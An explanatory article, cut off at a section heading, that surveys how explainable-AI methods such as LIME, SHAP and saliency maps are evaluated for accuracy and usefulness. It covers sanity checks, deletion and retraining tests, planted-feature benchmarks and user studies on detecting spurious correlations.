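# How to Tell Whether an AI Explanation Method Works Where It Is Used

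## What explanation methods produce, and what it would mean for one to work

An explanation method is a procedure that takes an AI model, and usually one of its outputs, and returns an account of why the model behaved as it did. People want these accounts because most modern models are very large collections of numbers adjusted during training, and people can't tell from reading those numbers why a model rejected a loan application or flagged a scan as suspicious. The field that builds these methods is called explainable AI, or XAI. The model being explained is called the target model.

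One example comes from fraud review. In *How can I choose an explainer?*, Jesus, Bento and colleagues (2021) attached explanation tools to a fraud model that an online retailer was already using. The model scores each payment's risk from 0 to 1000. *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2022), a second study at the same retailer, reports that the system approves payments below 500, refuses those above 617, and sends the ones in between to human analysts. For each payment under review, the analyst sees the order details, the score, and a list of six reasons, which are the features, out of 111, to which the tool assigns the largest contributions. Red marks features that pushed the score towards fraud, and green marks those that pushed it away.

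The list may be true, meaning that those six features drove the score, and it may be useful, meaning that the analyst decides better or faster with it. It may also be neither, and the analyst could not tell from the screen. Jesus and colleagues ran three popular tools, LIME, SHAP and TreeInterpreter, on the same payments and gave their lists the same layout. SHAP and TreeInterpreter shared 53% of their features, LIME and SHAP 41%, and LIME and TreeInterpreter only 23.5%, which is fewer than one and a half features out of six. The disagreement does not prove any of the lists false, because the tools define a feature's contribution differently and the field has no agreed definition. But an analyst who sees one list cannot tell that another tool would have given mostly different reasons for the same score. As for usefulness, neither study at this retailer found that the lists made decisions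 significantly more accurate than the score alone did.

### Kinds of explanation

The fraud tool's list is a feature attribution, which scores each part of the input for its influence on the output. LIME makes thousands of slightly altered copies of the input, runs the target model on all of them, fits a much simpler model to the results, and uses the simpler model's weights as the scores. SHAP uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. It treats the features as players and scores each one by the average change in the output when it joins the features already included, taken over every order in which they could join. For images, attribution usually takes the form of a saliency map, a heat map over the picture that marks the most influential regions. Attribution is the most common kind of explanation in practice. *Position* (Moshkovitz, Srinivas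 and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners who had used explanation methods and found that 70.6% had used attribution. Respondents named 16 different attribution techniques.

A counterfactual explanation names a change to the input that would have changed the output. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, give the example of a lender that refuses someone with an income of £30,000 and tells them that £45,000 would have got them the loan. Anyone with access to the model can check that statement by running the model on the higher income. The conclusions an applicant draws from the statement are harder to verify. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) describes a lender that advises an applicant with $4,000 in her account to raise the balance to $14,000. She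 will probably assume that $15,000 would also work and that a small change in her salary would not matter, but with a complex model either assumption can be wrong. There is also usually more than one counterfactual. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, imagines an applicant who would have got the loan with less debt and more savings, or with a job that paid $500 more a week. Which advice is better depends on how hard each change would be for that applicant.

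Other methods examine the model's internals. Some try to attach meanings to its activations, the intermediate numbers it computes while processing an input. *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data* (Stefanowski, 2026) describes image models that kept labelling people in neckties as not smiling. Researchers traced relevance scores backwards through the layers to identify the neurons, the network's individual units, most closely tied to the unwanted concept. For language models, a common tool is the sparse autoencoder, which splits activations into many features, few of them active at once, for researchers to label. Another, the natural-language autoencoder, turns an activation into a text description and learns to include enough detail to rebuild the activation from the text.

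Language models can also write explanations of their own answers. When a user asks which of two sentences makes no sense, a model may pick "He put an elephant into the fridge" and add that elephants are much bigger than fridges. That is a good reason, but the explanation alone doesn't show whether anything like a comparison of sizes took place inside the model.

### Accuracy and plausibility

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, name the two properties that the elephant example distinguishes. Accuracy, which they and most researchers call faithfulness, is how closely an explanation matches what actually drives the target model's output. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation seems to a person. An explanation can have either without the other. They worry about a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, reads the accompanying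 explanation, and takes it for the model's real reasoning. A convincing but inaccurate explanation may be the worst outcome in this case, because nothing about it would prompt the judge to check it.

So asking people whether an explanation looks right does not test its accuracy. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot judge accuracy because "if they understood the model, interpretation would be unnecessary". An odd-looking explanation is not evidence against the method either, because a model that has learned a silly rule from its data, such as the one about neckties and smiles, should get a silly-looking explanation.

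Plausibility and accuracy may still be correlated in practice. *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2024) compares explanations from several language models, using GPT-4o to judge plausibility and a measure based on the models' activations to assess accuracy. Models whose explanations were more plausible also tended to score higher on accuracy, but the sample is too small for this result to be reliable.

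Usefulness is distinct from both. To show this, Jacovi and Goldberg invented a tool that highlights random content words in a text when the target model's answer is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users trust the answers that come with sensible-looking highlights, so they make better decisions with the tool than without it, even though every highlight is false as an account of the model. Conversely, Moshkovitz and colleagues mention counterfactuals that match the model's decision boundary perfectly but are useless to the applicant because they call for a change of age or race.

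Not every researcher wants an explanation to describe the model. *Explainability in Focus* (Stumpf, Teso and Daly, 2025) records a seminar talk in which Peter Clark of the Allen Institute for AI defined an explanation as an argument for why a conclusion is valid, which need not reflect what the model did. By that definition, the elephant answer is fine as it stands. Clark would still test whether its facts are correct, whether its reasoning is sound, and whether the user can follow it. He would also test whether it helps the user predict the system's answers to other questions, which does concern the model.

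### Three levels of test

*Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) sorts tests of explanation methods by how much they involve people and real tasks, and recent surveys still use this scheme.

Functionally-grounded tests need no human participants. A program computes a score that stands in for quality, such as the length of the explanation, or how much the model's output changes when the program deletes the features the explanation ranks highest. Doshi-Velez and Kim thought such scores were most appropriate after experiments with people had validated that type of explanation. They also accepted these scores for immature methods and for cases where human experiments would be unethical.

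Human-grounded tests give people, often non-experts, a simplified task. Participants might choose the better of two explanations. In forward simulation, they see an input and an explanation and predict the target model's output, whether or not that output is correct. In counterfactual simulation, they also see the output and say what would have to change for the model to produce a different one. These tests suit general questions, such as which explanations people understand best under severe time pressure.

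Application-grounded tests use the real task in its real setting. For example, doctors diagnose patients with the explanations available, or students use a homework-hint system and then take a test. Doshi-Velez and Kim wanted the baseline to be demanding, so they proposed measuring how much explanations from other humans help with the same task.

For the fraud tool, a computed score might come from blanking out the six listed features and rerunning the model. A simplified study might ask students to guess the risk score from the list. An application-grounded study has the retailer's own analysts review real payments and counts the money that wrong decisions would cost. Amarasinghe and colleagues ran an application-grounded study, but only three analysts were available to take part.

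Because real users are scarce, *Are model explanations useful in practice?* (Chen and Talwalkar, 2023) treats the levels as successive stages of testing. Researchers first use easy but noisy tests to discard weak methods, then test the few that remain with real users. The paper adds a stage in which a machine-learning model receives the information a user would see and tries to do the user's task. This approach is useful only if results at earlier stages predict results at later ones. In 2017, Doshi-Velez and Kim listed as an open problem which computed scores could stand in for which real tasks.

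Tests at the same level can also measure different things. A computed score may measure how accurate an explanation is, only how short it is, or how well it matches what people expected to see, which is its plausibility.

### How often researchers test their methods

At a seminar organised by Stumpf and colleagues, Timo Speith reported that 160 publications had proposed nearly 250 properties for evaluating explanations. Researchers do not necessarily use these measures, and three groups have counted how often they do. Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2022), in *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*, read papers that introduce an explanation method. Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, searched a large bibliographic database. Moshkovitz and colleagues had a language model answer yes-or-no questions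 about recent conference papers.

| Count | Papers in the base | How the researchers judged them | Share tested with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nauta and colleagues | 312 that introduce a method, from 12 AI conferences, 2014–2020 | People read the main text, without appendices | 22% |
| Suh and colleagues | 18,254 with explainability terms in the title or abstract, over about a decade | Keyword search for human testing, then people read the 253 hits | 0.7% |
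| Moshkovitz and colleagues | 617 on explainability at NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, from 2023 on | A language model recorded what each paper claims | 11% |

The 0.7% figure needs the most caution because it is a lower bound, probably well below the true share. Suh and colleagues searched only titles and abstracts, and only for phrases in which a word such as "human" or "user" comes just before one such as "evaluation", "feedback" or "interview". They did not include "user study", a very common term, so they would have counted a paper as untested if it ran a user study but its abstract used no other name for it. They point out, however, that even if the true share were ten times higher, it would be only 7%.

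On closer reading, they found that 128 (54%) of the 237 relevant papers that did mention human testing in the title or abstract had run a study with people. Of those 128 papers, 13 did not give the number of participants, and many asked people little more than whether the explanation was explainable.

Nauta and colleagues give older but more detailed figures. Of the papers they reviewed, 33% offered only anecdotal evidence, meaning a few examples that looked reasonable. Another measure was user studies, which 22% of the papers included, but fewer than a quarter of those used domain experts in a real application, or about one paper in twenty overall. Some quantitative test appeared in 58% of the papers, but most of those measured only one or two properties, and one of the two most common properties was agreement with prior knowledge and beliefs.

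In the newest count, 56% of papers claim to test accuracy and 11% claim a user study. A language model recorded these claims, and when Moshkovitz and colleagues checked 25 of its answers by hand, they agreed with 88%. The difference between the 22% in the count by Nauta's group and the 11% in this one doesn't show a decline in user studies, because Nauta's group covered a wider range of conferences. When Moshkovitz's group applied the same questions to 2025 papers from one vision conference and one language conference, the share with user studies was between 19% and 20% at each.

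In the survey of 34 practitioners, which leaned heavily towards academics, 44.1% said they had not known how to check the quality of an explanation, and 23.5% had not evaluated correctness at all. Even so, 76.5% said the method had helped them moderately or significantly.

A missing user study is a problem when a method is supposed to help people but has not been tested with them. A method meant only to describe a network's internals for scientific purposes needs evidence of accuracy instead, and Jacovi and Goldberg would exclude human judgement from that test entirely.

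### Four views of what would count

The evidence needed to show that an explanation method works depends on its purpose, and researchers hold roughly four views of what that purpose is. In the first view, an explanation works if it is accurate about the target model, and a test should measure that accuracy separately from how convincing the explanation looks. In the second view, an explanation works if it benefits users. Chen and Talwalkar want proof that methods "can actually improve human-ML interactions" in the applications that motivated them, so the fraud list works only if analysts do better with it than with the score alone.

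A third view suits people who examine models for hidden faults. On this view, a method works if it provides uplift, meaning that an investigator finds more with it than with simpler methods, such as questioning the model directly.

People who hold the fourth view doubt that anyone can certify an explanation added after the fact. Rudin argues that high-stakes decisions call for models whose logic people can follow from the start. By that argument, the retailer should replace the fraud model with one of these instead of looking for a better list of reasons.

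## First view: an explanation must be accurate about the model

People who hold the first view put accuracy ahead of everything else because most uses of an explanation assume it is accurate. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, give two examples: a clinician may read an explanation to see whether a model's diagnosis rests on medically relevant evidence, and a developer may read one to find the irrelevant feature behind an error. If the explanation misdescribes the model, the clinician trusts the diagnosis for the wrong reason and the developer fixes the wrong thing, even if the explanation is short and clearly laid out.

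Lending law also supports this view. A US lender that refuses credit must send the applicant its principal reasons, and the official interpretation of the rule requires these to "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". The rule was meant partly to discourage discrimination, on the theory that lenders who have to explain their decisions are less likely to discriminate. That only works if the reasons are true, because otherwise a lender whose model relied on a protected characteristic could cite short credit histories instead, and applicants would find that believable.

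Few people would say that accuracy is enough. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ask, as a separate question, whether greater accuracy also helps people understand the model. Answering that requires experiments with people.

Accuracy is hard to test because nobody knows the correct explanation for an ordinary model. Researchers can avoid this problem by building models whose workings they know. In the tests below, they don't need to know the correct explanation. They change the model or its input and check whether the explanation fits what happens.

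### Scrambling the model

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced the learned weights of trained image classifiers with random numbers, starting at the output layer and working back towards the input. After each step they recomputed the saliency maps and measured how similar they were to the originals. They also randomised one layer at a time and left the rest unchanged. A network with random weights can't recognise a bird, so if a method gives it much the same map as the trained network, the map can't be showing what the trained network learned.

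In a second version of the test, the researchers shuffled the training labels, trained a network until it had memorised more than 95% of them, and compared its maps with those of a network trained on the true labels. If a network trained on CT scans with randomly assigned diagnoses produced the same explanations as one trained on the true diagnoses, those explanations would not explain anything about the link between a scan and its diagnosis.

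The plain gradient and GradCAM passed. The plain gradient measures how much the output would change if each pixel changed slightly, while GradCAM computes gradients at the last convolutional layer and produces a coarser map. Guided Backprop and Guided GradCAM failed, because their maps stayed almost the same however much of the network was random. Guided Backprop is a variant of the gradient that discards negative values on the way back through the network, and Guided GradCAM multiplies its map by GradCAM's. An edge detector, which uses no model, produces very similar pictures. This may partly explain why the failing methods had looked convincing, since many people expect a good explanation to show a crisp outline of the object.

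Integrated Gradients looks fine on this test if one keeps the signs of its scores, which show whether a pixel counted for or against the label, but bad if one ignores them. The method adds up gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one, then multiplies the total by the difference between the two images. After several rounds of scrambling, the bird was still visible in the map, but the signs lost their relation to the original signs almost as soon as the top layers were random.

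Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) raised a more serious problem in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*. They tested similar methods differently, by covering the highest-ranked regions of an image with blurred patches and measuring how far the output fell. Guided Backprop clearly beat the plain gradient and Integrated Gradients, so the two tests gave opposite results for the same method.

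Their first explanation is that noise does well on the scrambling test. The test rewards maps that change, and random static changes completely every time. Binder and colleagues proved that, under mild assumptions, SSIM, a common measure of image similarity, is lowest when two maps are uncorrelated, so a method that outputs static would get close to the best possible score. Gradients in deep networks resemble noise, which helps them pass.

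Their second explanation is that scrambling the upper layers leaves much of the model intact. If the lower layers don't respond to a lake in a photo, no upper layer can, whether trained or random, so an accurate map should leave the lake blank in both cases. Some networks also have skip connections, which carry signals past a layer unchanged. In one such network, Binder and colleagues scrambled a layer and found that the outputs still correlated strongly with the original ones. An accurate explanation ought to stay similar too, and it would score worse on the test for doing so.

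The test's result also depends on the task. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) repeats the test on images built to contain two objects, only one of which determines the label. Guided Backprop and the plain gradient both pass on these images. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) finds that results also depend on how the random weights are drawn, but confirms that methods that don't modify the gradients respond to scrambling.

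Binder and colleagues still accept the premise that an explanation should change when the model's behaviour does. They recommend using the test as a pass-or-fail check, but not to rank the methods that pass. This seems right, and researchers now use the test in roughly this way. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of evaluation methods, lists it among the measures of accuracy, and *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a reporting checklist, calls it necessary but not sufficient. *GeoXplain* (2026) applies it to maps for a weather-forecasting model. The maps pass, but the paper states that passing doesn't establish scientific validity. Researchers have also extended the idea to sparse autoencoders by training them on random networks.

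Even a pass-or-fail version of the test needs a measure of similarity and a threshold, and the result can depend on the measure. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) scrambled the last three layers of an image network and found that one method's maps were almost identical before and after on two measures (0.99 and 1.00, where 1 means no change), but clearly different on SSIM (0.45 to 0.56). *Playing the network backward* (2026) leaves out SSIM because of the work by Binder's group. In *qZACH-ViT* (2026), a study of medical images, one kind of map kept a similarity of 0.963 after scrambling, but only 10.9% of the patches in its most important tenth were also in the original's, about what chance would give. Two other methods in that study scored well on tests that alter the image, but the paper treats those scores with caution because the methods' maps barely changed by the usual measures after scrambling.

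### Deleting and inserting features

The other main family of tests changes the input rather than the model. If an explanation correctly identifies the features that drive the output, removing those features first should make the output drop quickly. *RISE* (2018) turned this idea into two scores for images, deletion and insertion, which are still popular.

Suppose a model computes f = 3a + b + 0c from three features. All three equal 1, so the output is 4. Removing a feature means setting it to a baseline of 0. An accurate explanation ranks the features in the order a, b, c. The deletion test removes them in that order, plots the output after each removal, and measures the area under the curve. The insertion test starts with all features at the baseline and adds them back in the same order.

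| Ranking | Output as features go (deletion) | Area, lower is better | Output as features return (insertion) | Area, higher is better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a, b, c | 4, 1, 0, 0 | 1.0 | 0, 3, 4, 4 | 3.0 |
| c, b, a | 4, 4, 3, 0 | 3.0 | 0, 0, 1, 4 | 1.0 |

The first area is the sum of the averages of neighbouring outputs (2.5, 0.5 and 0) divided by the three steps, which gives 1. The area depends only on the order of the features, so an explanation that scored them 3, 1 and 0 would tie with one that scored them 100, 2 and 1, although the second is badly wrong about how much each feature matters.

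When the input is three numbers, zero is a natural value for an absent feature, but photographs have no such value. Researchers have used black, grey, blur, random noise and shuffled pixels as the baseline, and the choice makes a large difference. In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) scored more than 15 attribution methods on over 2,000 images with several baselines. The deletion ranking of the methods changed from one baseline to the next, so someone could favour a particular method by choosing the baseline that suited it.

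They also proved that the problem arises in the simplest possible models. In a linear model, setting a feature to zero changes the output by the feature's weight times its value, so methods that multiply the gradient by the input score best. But adding random noise to the same feature in the same model changes the output in proportion to the weight alone, so the plain gradient scores best.

Insertion rankings were much steadier, but for a bad reason. Insertion starts with an image that contains only the baseline, and Picard and colleagues found that 80% of the score builds up while the image is still far from anything in the training data. Methods score well if they move the image out of this region in few steps. Most of the deletion score comes from images close to real ones, and *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) prefers deletion for that reason. It also notes that deletion favours sharp,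 concentrated maps, while insertion favours spread-out ones.

Deletion has the same problem to a lesser degree. A photo with a grey hole where the dog's head was is unlike the model's training images, so the output may fall because the image is strange, even if the head didn't matter. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how large this effect can be. Their classifier labelled 76.68% of ordinary ImageNet photos correctly. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels with a constant value, accuracy fell to 0.5%. But when they trained a new network on photos damaged in the same way, it reached 63.53%. So most of the information needed to classify the photos was still there, and the original network failed mainly because it hadn't been trained on such images.

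### Removing features and retraining

Hooker and colleagues built a test, ROAR (remove and retrain), around this finding. They compute an explanation for every training and test image and replace the highest-ranked pixels with the average colour. They then train a new network from scratch on the altered training images and measure its accuracy on the altered test images. They repeat the training five times for each share of pixels removed. By this test, the best explanation is the one whose highest-ranked pixels, when removed, lower the new network's accuracy most.

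One test of the idea used an artificial dataset with 16 features, only 4 of them informative, and the worst possible ranking, which puts the informative features last. Without retraining, accuracy dropped early, so the ranking looked fairly good. With retraining, accuracy stayed level until the test had removed 75% of the features and reached the informative ones. On real photos, the plain gradient, Guided Backprop and Integrated Gradients did no better than a random ranking. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, which combine many noisy estimates, did far better.

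Retraining solves the problem of strange inputs, but the network whose accuracy is measured is no longer the one that produced the explanations. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that a drop in accuracy is still good evidence that the removed pixels mattered to the original network. The lack of a drop is harder to interpret. If two features, a and b, always have the same value in the data, and the target model uses only a, then an accurate explanation will identify a. But when ROAR removes a, the new model learns to use b, so accuracy doesn't drop and the accurate explanation gets a bad score. *GANMEX* (2020) concludes that ROAR measures how well a method finds the key features of a dataset more than how well it describes a particular model.

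A method can even do well on ROAR without describing any model. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2023) gives a small proof using images of two pixels, each set by a coin flip, where the label is the value of the first pixel. One explanation method marks whichever pixel the model treats as important, so its map gives some information about the model. When it marks the second pixel, ROAR removes that pixel, and a new model can still read the label off the first. Another method always marks the first pixel, whatever the model. With that pixel removed, the new model can do no better than guess, so the method gets a perfect ROAR score even though its map is the same for every model.

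They then looked for the same effect in practice by blurring existing maps. Blurring doesn't use the model, so it cannot add information about it. With a standard Gaussian blur, ROAR scores improved in 76 of 81 comparisons, and scores on ROAD, a later variant meant to fix some of ROAR's flaws, improved in 78 of 81. This is probably because blurred maps remove solid blocks, which destroys more of a picture than removing scattered pixels. The difference also appears when no model is used to choose the pixels. On a dataset of bird photos, deleting half the pixels at random left a retrained network 71% accurate, while deleting one random rectangle of the same total size left it 28% accurate.

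### Whether the measures agree

Researchers have known for years that accuracy measures can conflict. Shanklin and colleagues prove that, even for a single output of a single model, a different explanation can score best on each of three well-known measures. Infidelity is the average squared gap between the change in output that an explanation predicts and the change that occurs. Here the test removes one feature at a time, so each feature's score should match the drop in output its removal causes. Sufficiency is the drop when only the top-ranked features remain, and comprehensiveness is the drop when those features are removed. Their example has four features and an output of 20, and it uses each explanation's top two features to calculate sufficiency and comprehensiveness.

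| Scores for features 1 to 4 | Top two | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 1 and 2 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

The first explanation gives the exact drop for every feature, so its infidelity is zero. It comes last on the other two measures because the features interact. With only features 1 and 2, the output is 1, but adding either of the other features raises it to 18 or 19. In an additive model such as 3a + b, sufficiency and comprehensiveness would always rank pairs in the same order, because removing a pair lowers the output by exactly what that pair contributes on its own.

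Shanklin and colleagues compared eight measures and argue that the conflict doesn't come from measurement error. A list of important features can mean either that the output depends on those features or that they are enough to produce it. The measure should therefore match how people will interpret the explanation. For instance, a developer deciding which feature to remove from a model needs to know which ones the output depends on, while a doctor may need to know whether the highlighted part of a scan is enough to support the diagnosis by itself.

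They applied this to a procedure that researchers at the US bank Wells Fargo had proposed for choosing which reasons to give for a credit refusal. The procedure uses Shapley values to divide the gap between the applicant's score and that of an approved reference profile, then lists the largest contributions. Shanklin and colleagues show that the procedure amounts to one particular accuracy measure, and that the lending rules justify only some of the choices built into that measure. A bank could therefore report a good accuracy score and still have to justify to the regulator why that score was the relevant one.

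Accuracy measures also disagree outside constructed examples. *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (2026) applied two of them to explanations that language models wrote for a set of common-sense questions. Each measure produced a yes-or-no result, and the two results conflicted in 48% of cases, averaged over four models, which is close to the 50% expected from two coin flips. This is only one dataset and one pair of measures, but it suggests that reporting just one of them could mislead.

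One response is to test the measures themselves. *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods* (2022) takes pairs of explanations in which one is more accurate than the other, and counts how often a measure ranks the more accurate one higher. This can expose a poor measure, but only if someone already knows which explanation is better. An explanation can also score high on one measure and still contain plain mistakes. Stefanowski cites experiments by Guidotti on tools that explain a model by imitating it with a simpler one. Some of the tools imitated the model closely but still missed relevant features or gave them the wrong weights.

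### Models that are right for the wrong reasons

Many people want explanations to help them catch models that reach correct answers through a shortcut, such as a marker on a medical image that happens to coincide with one diagnosis. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026) tested whether accuracy scores and other measures of explanation quality track reliance on shortcuts. They pasted pictures of clothing onto photographic backgrounds and added a shortcut that matched the correct label in 50%, 80% or 95% of training images. The shortcut was a coloured square in the corner, a particular type of background, or a tint over the whole image. At test time they assigned the shortcuts at random, so a model that relied on them would do worse.

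They then tried to correct the models with explanation-guided learning, which uses human annotations of the relevant evidence during training, in this case the outline of the garment. Some training objectives penalised the model when its saliency map fell outside the outline or failed to match it. Another put no constraint on the map and trained the model on extra images showing only the garment.

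Penalising the maps raised the share of importance inside the garment by up to 14 percentage points on average, but it raised accuracy without the shortcut by at most 1.6 points. Training on garment-only images improved accuracy by up to 4.8 points, and when the shortcut was a square or a background, it also shifted the models towards using the garment. However, it improved the maps less. A developer who judged the training by whether the maps highlighted the right object would therefore have chosen the less effective approach.

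The accuracy measure in this study, which is related to deletion, compares removing the most important pixels first with removing the least important first. It did not reliably rise when behaviour improved, either. When the background matched the label 95% of the time, garment-only training made an image network more robust and less dependent on the background, but the accuracy score fell for all six explanation methods.

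In one case, though, the accuracy score may have revealed a fault in the maps. With the coloured square at 95%, combining all the training objectives improved the model's behaviour and moved its maps strongly onto the garment, but the accuracy score dropped. Dembinsky and colleagues think the maps changed more than the model did, and so understated how much it still used the square. That is plausible, but the score can't confirm it, because it is computed from altered images and has the same weaknesses as other deletion tests.

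Some of the uncorrected models had very accurate explanations by this measure, because the maps highlighted the coloured square and the models were using it. Someone still has to look at the map and realise that a model shouldn't use a coloured square to tell whether a picture shows a shoe.

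## Testing accuracy on models whose workings are known

When researchers build a model whose workings they know, they can check an explanation method's answer directly, without scrambling the model or deleting features. How much this test proves depends on how firmly they know what the model does. Sometimes they know only that a feature matters more to one model than to another. A better design forces the model to rely on the feature. For a few small networks, researchers know every internal connection that affects the output.

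### Planted features

Yang and Kim (2019), in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, cut objects such as dogs and backpacks out of one photo collection and pasted them into scenes such as bedrooms and bamboo forests from another. Their benchmark, BAM, has ten kinds of object in ten kinds of scene, with 1,000 images of each pairing. They trained one network to name the object and another to name the scene. The object's pixels must matter more to the object network, though nobody knows exactly how much they matter to either. Removing the objects confirmed this difference. The object network's accuracy fell to 9.7%, about what guessing would give, while the scene network's rose from 94.0% to 95.5%.

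An accurate method should therefore give the dog a higher score in the object network than in the scene network. The difference was largest for GradCAM and TCAV, a method that measures how strongly the output depends on a concept the user defines with example images. Guided Backprop kept highlighting the dog's edges even as Yang and Kim varied how much the dog mattered, which is consistent with its failure on the scrambling test.

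BAM also includes a test that alters the pixels of a pasted dog until adding it leaves a network's outputs almost unchanged. Most methods still scored that region much higher with the dog than without it in over 80% of images. GradCAM and the plain gradient were the exceptions. But the plain gradient did poorly on the comparison between networks, so BAM doesn't give a single ranking either.

### Forcing a model to use the planted feature

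Planting a feature doesn't guarantee that the model will use it. In *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) imagine a cancer centre that stamps the time on its X-rays. Because many of the centre's patients have cancer, a network trained on its images and a general hospital's could diagnose cancer from either the timestamp or the tumours, and would classify most images correctly either way. If the network used the tumours but a tester assumed it used the timestamp, the tester would mark an accurate explanation as wrong.

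To make the other evidence useless, they first replace the real labels with labels chosen at random with equal probability. Nothing in the original images then predicts the label, so no network can have an expected accuracy above 50%. Then they add a feature, such as a watermark, to every image whose new label is positive. A network that now gets 95% right must be using the watermark. In a milder version, they keep each original label with probability r and flip it otherwise. With two classes, a network that ignores the watermark then has an expected accuracy of at most r or 1 − r, whichever is larger. If r is 0.8, 95% accuracy still proves that the network uses the watermark, but it may also be using the original content.

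The same procedure would work on tabular data. A tester could replace each outcome in a lender's records with the result of a coin flip, then change one column, such as the branch code, to match the new outcomes.

A network can use the absence of a feature as evidence. If positive images have a watermark at the top and negative images have one at the bottom, a network may rely only on the top. An accurate explanation of a negative prediction would then highlight the empty strip at the top. Zhou and colleagues therefore accept any attribution that falls where a planted feature could appear.

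In one study, researchers trained 100 networks to tell similar bird species apart, each on images with one of five planted changes: blur, dimming, a colour shift, pixel noise or a watermark. In the 70% of networks that got more than 95% right, nearly all of the attribution should have fallen inside the altered area. None of the five methods tested consistently placed it there. SHAP did best, averaging 69%, but the altered area covered about 40% of the image, so a random map would have scored about 40%. SHAP also found larger watermarks more reliably, although people need the most help with artefacts that are hard to see.

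For text, Zhou and colleagues gave beer reviews random labels, then changed every article to "the" in reviews labeled positive and "a" in those labeled negative. They used these reviews to test attention weights, which set how much each word contributes to a network's summary of a text and which some researchers treat as an explanation. The networks classified over 97% of reviews correctly, and the articles were the only clue to the labels. Yet the articles, which made up 7.9% of the words, received only 10.3% of the attention on average. By contrast, rationale models, which first select some words and then classify the text from those words alone, selected the articles almost perfectly. But when the articles were informative in only one half of each review, these models sometimes selected articles from the other half.

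### Planted faults

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, introduced four kinds of fault into image classifiers or their inputs and tested which ones attribution maps revealed.

| Planted fault | What the maps showed |
|---|---|
| Every bird in the training photos has a sky behind it and every dog a bamboo forest | The maps highlighted the background |
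| 10% of the training labels are wrong | A mislabelled image got much the same map as it would with the right label (similarity 0.73 to 0.99) |
| Some learned weights revert to random values | Maps from Guided Backprop and related methods barely changed |
| The input is unlike anything in the training data | Some maps looked normal, although the ranking of pixels was mostly unrelated to the normal one |

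The methods clearly succeeded only on the first fault, and Zhou's group disputes that result. The network could tell sky from bamboo 97% of the time without an animal in the picture, which Adebayo's group took as proof that it had learned to use the background. Zhou's group trained a network on the same data and found that it did well on both the backgrounds alone and the animals alone. A map that highlighted the animals might therefore have been accurate too.

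The 2020 study also asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company selling animal classifiers. They saw photos of dogs, the predicted breeds and the maps, and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend each model for sale. They rejected the models with wrong training labels or reset weights mainly because the predictions were wrong. The model that relied on backgrounds got median ratings of 2 or 3, depending on the type of map, and some participants still recommended it. Many participants could presumably recognise a wrong breed without the maps, so maps might matter more in a less familiar task.

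These maps did at least show the suspicious background. Detection is harder when a developer doesn't know what to look for. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested this case on hand X-rays, knee X-rays and dog photos in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They added a false cue (a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background) to the training images of one class. To check that the network relied on the cue, they added it to images that the network had assigned to other classes. A network counted as faulty only if it moved more than 85% of these images to the class with the cue, and as normal only if it moved fewer than 10% for every cue. This is better evidence than a high test score because it shows that adding the cue is enough to change the prediction, but the network may also use other features.

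A developer who suspects the tag can look at images that contain it. On the hand X-rays, the faulty network's maps had a similarity of 0.65 to 0.81 to an ideal map that marks only the tag. But maps from the normal network, which ignored the tag, still scored 0.46 to 0.61, so a highlighted tag is weak evidence that the network uses it. Guided Backprop performed best when the network used the tag but worst when the network ignored it. None of the methods reliably exposed the blurred background, even when the tester knew about it.

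A developer who doesn't suspect the tag may look only at images without it, so the maps have no tag to mark. She could then notice a problem only if the faulty network's maps looked odd in general. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that they don't, though their results support this less clearly than the paper suggests. For three of the four methods, the faulty network's maps were only weakly similar to the normal network's (0.35 to 0.39), so the fault did change them. But a developer who has only the faulty network has no normal maps to compare them with.

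Two hundred people, about half of whom had trained a model before, then rated dog-breed classifiers. Only some were told beforehand about the possible false cues. Those who weren't told gave the faulty model a median rating of 4 out of 5 with no explanation and 3 with each of three kinds of explanation, so the explanations made them warier but not enough to reject the model. Among those who were told, only the group with TCAV rejected it, with a median of 2. TCAV users have to choose which concepts to test, so the method can find only a cue that someone already suspects.

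### Networks with known circuits

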